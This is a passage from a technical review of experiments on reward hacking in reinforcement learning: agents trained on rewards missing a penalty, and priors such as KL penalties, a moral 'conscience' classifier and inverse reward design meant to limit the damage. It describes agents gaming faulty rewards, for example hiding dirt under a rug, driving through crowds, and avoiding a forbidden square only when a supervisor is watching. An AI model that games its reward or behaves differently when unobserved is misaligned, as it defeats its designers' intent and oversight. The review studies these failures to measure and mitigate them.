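In the epidemic, the agent's training reward counted public health and economic health but not politics. The larger network imposed strict rules earlier than the smaller one, and so kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. It did very well on both terms in its reward. The harm was entirely political, because strict rules are unpopular when the public sees few signs of infection.

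Pan and colleagues kept each distortion fixed and varied how well the agent could optimise. They changed the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment. They also made three smaller checks:

- In Riverraid, longer training with too little weight on smooth movement first raised the intended reward and then lowered it, although the table lists this distortion as harmless.
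- In traffic, letting the agent control its acceleration more finely left the training reward about the same and lowered the intended reward.
- In the epidemic, testing more of the population gave the agent better information, and the intended reward fell slightly.

Each of these experiments tested only one size of omission, so they can't show how much of the political cost a designer could remove before behaviour changed. They do show that the answer may depend on the network's size. An experimenter who used only small networks could delete the political cost, see little change and wrongly conclude that the term was redundant. The networks were also tiny by current standards (some had only a few dozen units), so we can infer little about present-day systems from the sizes at which behaviour shifted.

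The researchers also tried to detect the shifts without using the intended reward, by comparing each policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. When speed replaced travel time at the merge, the average difference over a whole run ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The gap between the largest and smallest differences ranked them correctly 71% of the time. For the missing political cost, the figures were 60% and 88%. The average worked better for the other three distortions. A small average distance from a trusted policy is therefore weak evidence that an agent has kept that policy's good behaviour.

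### Correlation as a measure of omission size

Pan and colleagues tested whether these failures arose because the training rewards were poor substitutes for the intended ones. They measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 runs, once for a policy from the first 1% of training and once for the policy with the highest training reward. The correlation was usually lower after training but still clearly positive. Among the cases they examined, only the merge with speed in place of travel time gave a negative correlation. The most strongly correlated pairs did no harm and the negatively correlated pair did the most, so correlation gave some indication of harm, but a clearly positive correlation did not rule it out.

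One reason is that correlation depends on the behaviour that produced the data. Suppose the delivery robot's reward, apart from collisions, has a standard deviation of 1 point, and each collision subtracts 20 points and is independent of the rest of the reward. If the robot hits somebody once in 10,000 deliveries, the correlation between the rewards with and without the collision penalty is 0.98. If it hits somebody in half of its deliveries, the correlation is 0.10, although the penalty is completely omitted in both cases. A designer who checks the reward on careful robots will therefore see almost nothing wrong with it.

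Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, defined reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reasonable training reward correlates with the intended reward under the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for that training reward does worse on the intended reward than the base policy did. They tested the definition in three of the earlier simulators, a language-model task and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the two rewards were correlated under the base policy, but the correlation broke down under optimisation. The table gives the median intended reward over five seeds for the four environments without language models.

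| Environment | Base policy | Trained on distorted reward | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

For the insulin simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues treated the patient's health as the intended goal and saving money as the distortion. Pan and colleagues had done the reverse, taking the view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. Whether that counts as harm depends on which reward the designer intended.

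Laidlaw and colleagues also proved how far a correlation can be trusted. Write r for the correlation under the base policy and g for the agent's gain in training reward over that policy, measured in standard deviations. The gain in intended reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) · [g − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the states and actions that the agent visits have moved from those of the base policy. With r = 0.98 and a gain of one standard deviation, the bound guarantees an improvement as long as χ² stays below about 25. Moving from one collision in 10,000 deliveries to one in two gives a χ² of about 2,500, counting each delivery as a single step. The high correlation therefore guarantees nothing about the robot that drives through crowds. An experimenter who uses correlation to measure omission size needs to calculate it on harmful runs as well as careful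 ones, and to report which runs went into it.

### Rewards at measured distances

Karwowski and colleagues came closer to a graded design by mixing two rewards, because this varied the distortion itself. They tested cliffs, branching trees, grids with up to 14 squares a side, and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew both rewards at random. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the mixtures ranged from near copies of the intended reward to rewards almost unrelated to it. They then calculated a policy for each mixture at many levels of optimisation pressure.

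The 19.3% figure mentioned earlier covers only cases in which the intended reward rose and then fell. It leaves out harmful distortions under which the intended reward climbed steadily to a poor level and stayed there. The loss in an omission experiment, J_none(0) − J_none(α), would include that harm.

More distant rewards produced larger falls, and the falls began at lower pressure. But in a follow-up experiment on random environments, the angle between the rewards accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the size of the fall. The number of states made no detectable difference. So even a good measure of how much was omitted is a poor predictor of the loss in any one environment, and an experimenter has to measure that loss directly.

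Karwowski and colleagues extend the geometric explanation given earlier. Under steepest ascent, an idealised form of training, each new stretch of the policy's path gains no more training reward per unit of distance than the one before. The path bends further and further from the direction of the training reward, and at some point following it may also start to reduce the intended reward.

This gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the training reward and the intended reward is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the training reward is sure to raise the intended reward if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees. The training reward gained per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so this condition holds as long as that gain is more than sin θ times its maximum. In the earlier example of a dominant collision penalty, removing a quarter of the penalty's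 weight turned the reward by 5.5 degrees, so training could continue until the gain fell to about 10% of the maximum. Removing the whole penalty turned the reward by 71.6 degrees, so training would have to stop once the gain fell below 95% of the maximum.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the intended reward on average, depending on the type of environment. Losses varied widely between runs. In the random environments, the average loss was about 10%, but half of the runs lost roughly 0.1% or less. The rule also needs an upper limit on θ, which is hard to supply for the omissions that matter most here, because a designer who has forgotten a penalty doesn't know that the reward is 71.6 degrees off.

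Stopping early could still be a useful control in the graded experiment. It contains no norms, but it keeps the policy from moving too far, as a normative base policy with a KL penalty does. If it prevents as much of the loss as the prior does while reducing deliveries by the same amount, the norms have probably added little.

### The same reward under a different training setup

A loss curve may also depend on the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its intended score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The training reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

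They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the rewards by the intended score the agents collected. They then ranked the rewards again after changing either the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, or the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. The rankings barely agreed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. At 0.07, the value for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, two rewards picked at random keep their order only about 53 or 54 times in 100.

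Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Among 107 rewards written by human experts, the rank correlation between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward gave a score of about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Booth and colleagues chose this reward because the gap was so large, and when they ran 30 more trials, the higher score fell to between 95,000 and 183,000. The gap was still large, but the first estimate was probably too high. An experimenter who searches a curve for its steepest drop can overestimate the drop in the same way, so it's worth repeating the training around it with new seeds.

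These results may overstate the problem for the graded design. Booth and colleagues summed the score over all of training, so a reward that only slowed learning ranked low even if the final behaviour was good. Their rewards also differed in up to four numbers at once, and they used a single type of environment. A curve for one penalty, scored after training has finished, could well be more stable. Still, an experimenter who wants to make a general claim about a prior should repeat at least a few omission sizes with a second algorithm.

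Booth and colleagues also warn about ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of a system to see what it contributes. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may drop without it only because the reward no longer suits the system. Suppose a designer adjusted the delivery robot's penalties until it drove well with a normative prior. Switching off the prior would then make the robot drive worse, even if different penalties would have worked just as well without it. To avoid this, the experimenter should fix the intended reward first, then put equal effort into tuning the learning settings with and without the prior.

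The errors people make when designing rewards are also more complicated than scaling down a single weight. When Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to design a reward for the same grid, 53% submitted one whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Most had judged how good each situation was by itself, without considering how rewards add up over time. One expert gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy for that reward was to keep drinking and never eat.

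### Changing a single reward term

Some studies have varied one reward term and kept the others fixed, but they tested only a few values. The walking-robot tests described earlier compared different penalties for entering people's discomfort zones. Jueng's three pit rewards show that behaviour changes, but they are too few to show at what reward value. Because learning was poor at +5, a curve drawn through the three points would put the change in the wrong place.

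More recently, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot in a grid with four patches of dirt (*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*). The robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a simple sensor registers both as clean. The intended reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin. A penalty with weight λ applies to each patch the robot hides and to any dirt it is still carrying at the end.

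Osei proved that the sensor's total always equals the dirt delivered plus the dirt hidden or abandoned. Leaving aside some extra guidance that doesn't change the best policy, the training reward therefore comes to

delivered + (1 − λ) × (hidden or abandoned).

At λ = 1 this is the intended reward, and at λ = 0 the penalty is gone, so the omission size is α = 1 − λ. The experiment used only λ = 0 and λ = 2 (α = 1 and α = −1), so it tested neither the intended reward nor any partial omission of the penalty.

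The robot trained without the penalty hid two patches and delivered none, while the robot trained with it hid none and delivered two. But the second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. The preprint's figures for the first robot are also slightly inconsistent, since its sensor score implies three cleared patches and the accounting lists two. Giving every robot the same training and setting λ to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 would be an easy way to measure how the robot's behavior changes with λ.

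Changing one weight can also replace one kind of bad behaviour with another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on training language models, warns that adjusting the weights in a sum of rewards shifts an exploit without removing it. Experimenters should therefore record the agents' behaviour as well as their scores at each omission size.

### From these results to a graded experiment

The epidemic results from Laidlaw and colleagues give the two endpoints of a curve for agents without a prior. Agents trained on the intended reward scored −2.65 on it, and agents whose reward left out the political cost scored −29.57, a loss of about 27 points. That loss is the denominator in the share of loss prevented at full omission. It is clearly above zero, but the second group's scores had a standard deviation of nearly 7 points across five seeds, so a precise estimate would need more seeds. In the tomato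 results, agents trained on the intended reward scored 8.54, while some agents trained on the distorted reward but held close to the base policy scored 9.17. The agents trained on the intact reward had evidently not learned the best policy, so the score at α = 0 isn't always the highest possible.

Behavior can shift abruptly between the two ends, so an experiment that tests only a few omission sizes could miss the prior's effect. Suppose robots without the prior start driving through crowds at α = 0.52, and robots with it at α = 0.73. An experimenter who tests only 0.5 and 0.75 will find both groups safe at the first size and both harmful at the second. The prior will appear to do nothing, although it kept the robots safe while about another fifth of the penalty was removed. The experimenter should therefore find the α at which each group becomes harmful before concluding that the prior failed.

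None of these studies measured a normative prior, so they can't show whether one would have prevented any of the losses. Some of the losses are also poor tests of one, because social norms give little guidance on how much a patient should spend on insulin and none on random numbers in a grid. The blocked slip road would be a better test, because most drivers would recognise stopping there indefinitely as bad conduct, and the loss without a prior is already known to be large.

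## Experiments that add a prior while the omission stays fixed

To test a normative prior fairly on the blocked slip road, the experimenter would have to train agents with and without the prior on the same faulty reward. Several teams have made comparisons of this kind in other environments. They kept the omission at one size, usually α = 1, so their results give a point or two on each curve but don't show its shape. Most of these experiments could vary the size of the omission with a fairly small change.

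### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their lava-avoiding agent in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The designer's map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contain 5% lava. The comparison agent plans with the reward as written, which includes no penalty for lava.

The other agent infers what the designer wants, using Bayes' rule as described earlier. This requires a model of how designers write rewards. In the notation used before, with w̃ for the written weights and w* for the intended ones, the model is

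P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where φ̃ lists the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's environment M̃. The product w*·φ̃ is therefore the score that the intended reward gives to that behaviour. The number β measures how well designers write rewards, and has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty. At β = 0 they write rewards at random, and at a high β they nearly always write one that works well where they tested it. The posterior is then

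P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*),

where Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Computing Z exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each of those rewards. The researchers instead used a sample of rewards, or treated the written reward as if the designer had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times.

The delivery robot example shows how β affects what the robot infers from a missing penalty. Suppose the designer either wants the 20-point penalty for knocking someone over or is indifferent, and writes either the full penalty or none. The robot starts out 90% sure that the designer wants the penalty, then finds none. If the designer tested it on the crowded street, the omission sent it through the crowd. A designer who wants the penalty values that route at −6 points and the way round at 2. At β = 0.5, such a designer would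 leave out the penalty about 2% of the time and an indifferent one about 73% of the time, so the robot's confidence falls to 18%. At β = 0.1, it falls only to 84%. If the designer tested the robot on empty streets, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour, so the robot stays 90% sure whatever β is.

The agent then draws a sample of candidate rewards from the posterior and picks the plan whose worst score across the sample is highest. This makes it cautious even when the evidence suggests caution is unnecessary. If each candidate has an 18% chance of penalising collisions, a sample of 20 has a 98% chance of including at least one that does, so the delivery robot would almost always go round the crowd, even though the designer probably doesn't mind collisions. Drawing more candidates makes the agent more cautious without adding information about norms.

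The planner did much better when it took the worst candidate separately at each step than when it took one worst candidate for the whole route, probably because a different candidate can then be the worst for each kind of terrain. The planner also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every feature can change a worst-case plan, though it never changes an ordinary one. The best reference point was the average behaviour in the training map, which makes the agent fall back on what it would have done there.

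The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. When the robot could recognise lava as a separate terrain, the inferring agent reliably avoided it. The agent also coped with a second fault, in which two sensors that had always agreed gave different readings for lava, one indicating grass and the other a target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers for each square. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, and the agent still avoided lava. All the methods did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort squares into those three terrains, because the classifier could label a lava square as a target.

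As the pot of gold example showed, this agent is cautious about lava without knowing that lava is bad. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) measures knowledge and caution separately by running two planners on the same posterior. The first maximises expected reward, and its loss shows how accurate the inferred rewards are, while the second avoids risk, and its loss shows how much performance suffers from the uncertainty. The first planner behaves as if the average candidate were the true reward. If the candidates for lava's weight are positive as often as negative, they average about zero, and that planner would drive straight through the lava.

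To make this experiment graded, the experimenter should add lava to the designer's training map before scaling the lava penalty, so that the written penalty affects the agent's inference. Without lava on that map, φ̃ and the posterior are the same at every α, so the inferring agent's rate of avoiding lava would be flat across omission sizes by construction. The share of lava in the map could also serve as a second scale, from a situation the designer never pictured to one the designer knew well.

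### A classifier trained on a comic strip

Al Nahian and colleagues used the comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* for their prior. Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so the stories are already labelled. In earlier work, the classifier reached up to 90% accuracy on the comic, and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text. It gives each description of an action one score for normative behaviour (N) and one for non-normative behaviour (U). The researchers combined these scores with the task reward in three ways, and compared the results with the same learning algorithm trained on the task reward alone.

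| Agent | What the classifier changes |
|---|---|
| GG-pos | Multiplies the task reward by N |
| GG-mix | Multiplies the task reward by N − U |
| GG-shaped | Multiplies the network's score for each available action by N − U, and leaves the reward alone |

The first two methods multiply the normative score by the task reward, so the prior has no effect wherever the task reward is zero. In Clerk World, the agent works in a post office and earns a small reward for each form it stamps. It can also help customers and a co-worker, but each time it does, one form stops earning any reward. Helping has a task reward of zero, so even a perfect normative score can't make up for the lost form. GG-pos and GG-mix learned to help almost nobody, just like the agent without a prior. By the paper's own formulas, the normative reward for helping was exactly zero, so a larger scale would not have helped, although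 the paper suggests that the reward was probably too small to compensate.

GG-shaped alters the choice of action at every step, whether or not the step earns a reward. In Clerk World, it took two to six times as many normative actions as the other agents.

Multiplication worked better in Superhero World, where the violent way to stop the robbery is shorter. The agent earns one reward for obtaining information and another for stopping the robbery, so the violent or peaceful act can itself earn the reward. If both endings give 1 point and the classifier scores the peaceful one 0.9 and the violent one 0.4, the peaceful ending is worth a slightly longer route. GG-pos and GG-mix took the peaceful route almost every time, while the agent without a prior learned to prefer the violent one. GG-shaped chose peaceful actions more than half the time, but not consistently. All four agents earned the full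 task reward. If the violence had come a step or two before the reward, multiplication would not have directly affected the violent act.

Multiplication could do active harm in an omission experiment, because part of a penalty stays in place. Suppose the robot loses 20 points for knocking a person over, and the classifier gives that action an N of 0.1. GG-pos would cut the penalty to 2 points. If N − U is −0.5, GG-mix would turn the penalty into a reward of 10 points, or 5 points if half of the penalty were missing, so the robot would gain the most from hitting people when the designer had written the penalty in full. The rewards described for the three text worlds are all positive, so the problem didn't arise there. GG-shaped has a similar weakness, since the network's score for an action can also be negative. Subtracting a fixed amount for bad actions avoids both problems.

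In Playground World, about 40% of the actions GG-pos and GG-shaped took were labelled normative, while the agent without a prior learned to skip such actions. The GG-pos result is puzzling because those actions earn no task reward, so multiplication can't have increased their reward. Perhaps rescaling the other rewards weakened the incentive to finish quickly. A shuffled classifier would test that explanation.

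The clearest drop in task score was in Clerk World, where GG-shaped earned only about 40% of the highest score. Whether the help was worth that drop depends on how much the designer values it, which the study never specifies. Suppose there are ten forms worth 1 point each, and helping one person means stamping one fewer form. An agent that stamps four forms and helps six people scores 4 + 6v, where v is the value of helping one person, while an agent that stamps all ten scores 10. The prior raises the total only if v is above 1. Without an intended reward that fixes v, nobody can calculate what share of the loss the prior prevented.

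The results also depended heavily on how the actions were worded. The researchers had fifty crowd workers describe the actions, kept three descriptions of each, and trained GG-mix in Superhero World on one set of descriptions at a time. With two sets, the agent strongly preferred peaceful actions. With the third, the classifier gave some actions the opposite of their correct label, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent behaviour. A graded experiment should therefore use the same descriptions at every omission size, then repeat the whole experiment with other sets, just as it repeats runs with several seeds.

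Superhero World would suit a graded experiment if the designer added an explicit penalty for violence and then reduced it, but the designer would need to choose the omission sizes carefully. Suppose stopping the robbery earns 1 point, the violent route takes 8 steps and the peaceful one 10, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5%. If the full penalty is 1 point, an agent without a prior turns violent only once α, the fraction of the penalty omitted, passes 0.9. At 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 the agent would stay peaceful anyway, so a prior would have no violence to prevent. The researchers point out that scaling the classifier's output would change how strongly GG-shaped favours normative actions, so an experimenter could also vary the prior's strength.

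### An artificial conscience in 25 adventure games

Larger worlds give an agent many more ways to do harm. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking morally significant events and rating their severity from 1 to 3. Rudeness counts as 1, theft as 2 and killing a person as 3. Two annotators who labelled the same 42 scenarios agreed on the severity 95% of the time.

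The games reward progress through puzzles. They often don't penalize harm, and some reward it. In expert-written playthroughs, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral. A prior therefore has to outweigh some mistaken incentives as well as fill in missing penalties.

The conscience is a language model, RoBERTa-large, trained to judge everyday moral situations. It reads each possible action as a short sentence, such as "I steal the lamp", and scores how immoral it is. The agent without a conscience estimates the future reward Q of each action and favours the highest. The conscience changes this to

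Q′ = Q − γ if the immorality score exceeds a threshold, and Q′ = Q otherwise.

Because the method subtracts γ, it works even where the game gives no reward. The researchers set γ to 10 in every experiment, which in effect bans any action above the threshold. They also tried a perfect conscience that used the annotations, and a 0.5-point penalty in the reward itself. Immorality in the table is the total severity of harm to others in one episode.

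| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Conscience model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect conscience | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward penalty, judged by the model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, judged by the annotations | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Random actions | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Expert play-through | 14.12 | 100% |

The conscience model reduced immorality by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its own figures.) Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but *Starcross* and *Moonmist* account for about half of the total reduction. Across the other 23 games, it fell by about 26%. The large reduction in *Starcross* came from agents that made no progress in the game, with or without the conscience.

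Completion barely fell, which suggests that the prior hardly hindered the agents. But these agents completed less than 4% of a game on average, ranging from almost nothing in some games to about 12% in *Zork III*, so they probably missed most of the points where harmful acts are rewarded. The experts finished every game and scored 14.12 for immorality, even though their routes contain few unnecessary immoral acts. A more capable agent with the same prior might get stuck at a puzzle that requires theft.

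The study has three of the four combinations in a two-by-two version of the factorial design. The agent whose reward is penalized according to the annotations has the missing term restored, at one particular weight, and the agent with no conscience has it removed. Adding the conscience model while the term is removed closes about two thirds of the gap in immorality between those two agents. The study doesn't combine the conscience with the restored penalty, so the share of loss prevented is unknown. The table also doesn't show whether it is better to change the agent's choices or its reward, because the researchers subtracted 10 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

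The gap between the conscience model and the perfect conscience shows how much depends on the quality of the prior. The model scored 63.4% on a hard set of moral questions. To limit false alarms, the researchers used the games' own annotations to set the threshold at which it flagged 10% of harmless actions. The prior therefore contained a little information from the judge, although the agents never trained on the annotations. Subtracting in proportion to the score, instead of using a threshold, raised immorality to 2.42 and cut completion to 3.08%. A model trained to judge how pleasant a situation is did worse overall, with immorality of 2.44, but led to fewer of the most serious acts. A conscience that judges only the action can also miss consequences that a reward term would count.

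The annotations make a graded version easy to build. The experimenter would subtract 0.5 × (1 − α) points for each immoral act and train agents with and without the conscience at every α. With six omission sizes, two groups, 25 games and the study's five starting points per game, the full suite needs 1,500 training runs for a single seed. Using only the five games that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for tuning would reduce this to 300. As a control, a third group could have a conscience that bans the same number of actions at random.

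*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) applies the prior only after training, by adjusting the choices of finished game-playing agents, and includes a setting for its strength. At a strength of 0.5, ethical violations fell by an average of 62 points and power-seeking by 67.3 points, and the agents behaved better than others shaped during training. An experimenter could train one set of agents at each omission size without a prior, then test many strengths on them without retraining. The method can also push behaviour the other way, which makes it easy to check that the prior affects the conduct it is meant to affect. But an agent that never trains with the prior has no chance to learn its loopholes, so good results would be weak evidence about priors that are in place during training.

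### Holding an agent to familiar states

The KL penalty discussed earlier compares the actions of two policies. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compared the states that the policies reach, because small differences in action can add up. Suppose a base policy moves a robot left or right with equal probability, and the trained robot moves left 55% of the time. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.005 per step. But after 900 steps, the trained robot is on average 90 steps left of where it started, a position that the base policy reaches or passes in about one run in 700.

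In the insulin simulator, for example, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy to save money. Its actions were close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. To penalise such drift, the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states from the base policy's, and reduced the agent's reward in states that were unusual for the base policy.

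They also tried the χ² divergence in place of KL. KL grows in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between how often the agent and the base policy visit a state, whereas χ² grows exponentially with that logarithm. For the robot's position after 900 steps, KL is about 4.5 and χ² is about 7,700. The table gives the intended reward for agents trained on the distorted rewards from the last section, with the best penalty strength for each method.

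| Penalty on | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| States, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
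| Base policy alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

Every method avoided the very large losses of the agents with no penalty. In the epidemic and insulin simulators, though, a penalty on actions left the agent no better than the base policy, while a penalty on states allowed some improvement. The best method closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the intended reward in the insulin simulator, but only about a fifth of it in the epidemic simulator.

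These figures are probably a little optimistic, because finding the best penalty strength required the intended reward, which a designer with a faulty reward doesn't have. The medians also hide some failures. For the KL penalty on states in traffic, the median was −1.34 but the standard deviation across five seeds was 22.6, so at least one run must have performed very badly.

In traffic, the base policy is a kind of normative prior, because a model of ordinary human driving includes the norm against stopping indefinitely on a slip road. Nobody had to identify that norm for the model to include it.

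In the epidemic experiment, omitting the political cost from the reward lowered the score of agents without a penalty by about 27 points. The best agent with a penalty scored −10.24, but nobody trained such an agent on the intact reward. If it also scored −10.24 there, the penalty prevented 100% of the loss. If it scored −2.65, as agents without a penalty did, the penalty prevented 72%. The higher percentage would be the worse result, because it would mean that the penalty kept the agent from scoring better even when the reward was right.

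A graded version would scale the political cost while keeping the penalty strength fixed. This departs from the researchers' theory, in which the strength should be proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the training reward and the intended one. As the omission shrinks, r approaches 1 and the recommended strength approaches 0. An experimenter who followed the formula would change the prior and the omission together, and could not separate their effects.

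*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses worst-case reasoning, as in Lavaland, and trains the agent against an adversarially chosen reward. It reports better worst-case performance and more stable results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Neither method includes social norms.

### When no penalty strength works

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested whether any penalty strength could stop the harmful policy and still allow improvement. The study compared three policies in each of four gridworlds: a safe one that had stopped learning, one that exploits the faulty reward, and one trained on the intended reward. Each policy's penalised score is J − λD, where J is its training reward, D is its distance from the safe policy, and λ is the penalty strength.

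For the right policy to beat the safe one, λ must be less than (J_right − J_safe) / D_right. If the exploiting policy is further from the safe policy than the right one is, λ must also be greater than (J_exploit − J_right) / (D_exploit − D_right). Suppose the safe, right and exploiting policies earn 5, 7 and 12 points in training, and the right and exploiting policies are at distances of 2 and 4 from the safe one. Then λ must be both below 1 and above 2.5, which is impossible. If the exploiting policy were at a distance of 10, any λ between 0.625 and 1 would work. A penalty can therefore pick out the right policy only when exploiting the reward moves the agent far from the safe policy for each extra point it gains.

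The table gives the percentage of the ten seeds in which at least one value of λ worked. The researchers used two partly random versions of each policy. One chose better actions with higher probability, and the other made a random move 5% of the time and otherwise chose the best action.

| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
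| Graded choice, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Graded choice, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The average over all 16 results is 26%, and the figure for a single gridworld can change from 0% to 60% depending on how randomness is added. Even the successes may need a different λ for each seed.

The results for tomato watering seem to conflict with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose best agents did better on that task than agents trained on the intended reward. Both teams adapted the task from the same collection of gridworlds, but they used different base policies and asked different questions. Opryshko and colleagues ranked three finished policies and trained none under the penalty. Training under it could produce a fourth policy, better than the safe one but worse than the best. Their test therefore shows that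 a penalty often can't select the best policy, but it doesn't show that a penalty can't help.

The same inequalities also predict the results of a graded experiment. In the example where no λ worked, suppose the exploiting policy's 12 points are its training reward at α = 1, and the full penalty for its harm is 10 points. At omission size α, the policy then earns 2 + 10α. The upper limit on λ stays at 1, while the lower limit is 5α − 2.5. At α = 0.5 any λ below 1 works, at α = 0.6 λ must be between 0.5 and 1, and from α = 0.7 no λ works. An experimenter who fixed λ at 0.5 would see the prior fail at α = 0.6 and might blame the whole method, although a larger λ below 1 would still have worked.

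Opryshko and colleagues instead propose filtering the agent's experience. When the reward for a step differs noticeably from what the agent expected, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it. It scores both with the agent's current estimate of future reward and discards the experience if learning from it leads to a lower score. The estimate comes partly from earlier training on data in which the agent couldn't exploit the reward. In seven environments, agents with the filter did about as well as agents trained on the intended reward, while agents without it exploited the faulty reward.

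Much of the benefit came from the earlier training. In five of the seven environments, an agent that kept using the rewards it had learned during that training, with no filter, also matched agents trained on the intended reward. Without the earlier training, the filter made no difference in the one environment where the researchers tested this.

This prior can replace a missing penalty only if the earlier data contained that penalty. Suppose the delivery robot first trained on empty streets. When it later pushes through a crowd, it still loses the usual 0.1 points per second and earns the usual 10 points for the delivery, so nothing looks unexpected and the filter never runs. Even if the filter did run, it would approve the faster route.

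Absent Supervisor is different because the earlier data did contain the penalty. The shortest path to the goal crosses a square that the designer always wants the agent to avoid. In the first stage, a supervisor is always present and crossing the square is penalized. In the second, the supervisor is present in only half of the episodes, and there is no penalty in the others. The agent can see whether the supervisor is present, so this is the kind of omission that switches a term off in some episodes, with α = 0.5. The filtered agents kept avoiding the square about as well as agents trained on the intended reward. Those that relied on the learned rewards alone did not, and nine of the ten scored below the worst agent trained on the intended reward. Varying how often the supervisor appears in the second stage, from always to never, would give the whole curve over α.

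## Language models trained on incomplete or corrupted rewards

An experimenter can switch off a separate classifier but not the norms a language model has learned from text, because those norms are stored in the same parameters as its grammar and arithmetic. A model with those parameters reset to random values can't write sentences, so it can't earn rewards for them.

Skipping instruction training doesn't remove the norms either, so a raw pretrained model is a poor substitute for an agent without a prior. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four pretrained models that had no such training. Their method has a model label statements such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as true or false. It then searches, without using any human labels, for the set of labels that is most consistent and that makes each label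 easiest for the model to predict from the others. On 2,024 everyday moral judgements, the resulting labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models, although the smaller of two Llama models did little better than chance when asked directly. On commonsense moral questions, the accuracy of Mistral-7B rose from 67% to 96%.

Researchers instead compare different base models, the models from which reinforcement learning starts. Under a KL penalty, as shown earlier, the base policy acts like a fixed extra reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algebra to describe the difference between any two language models as an implicit reward, proportional to ln[π₂(a)/π₁(a)]. Changing the base model is therefore like adding a reward term. But this term includes everything the two models do differently, including how well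 they reason, so comparing base models can't isolate the effect of their norms.

### Wrong answers in rising shares

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closest to a graded experiment on language models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained models to solve problems with a reward of 1 if the final answer matched a stored answer and 0 otherwise. The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model write several replies to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

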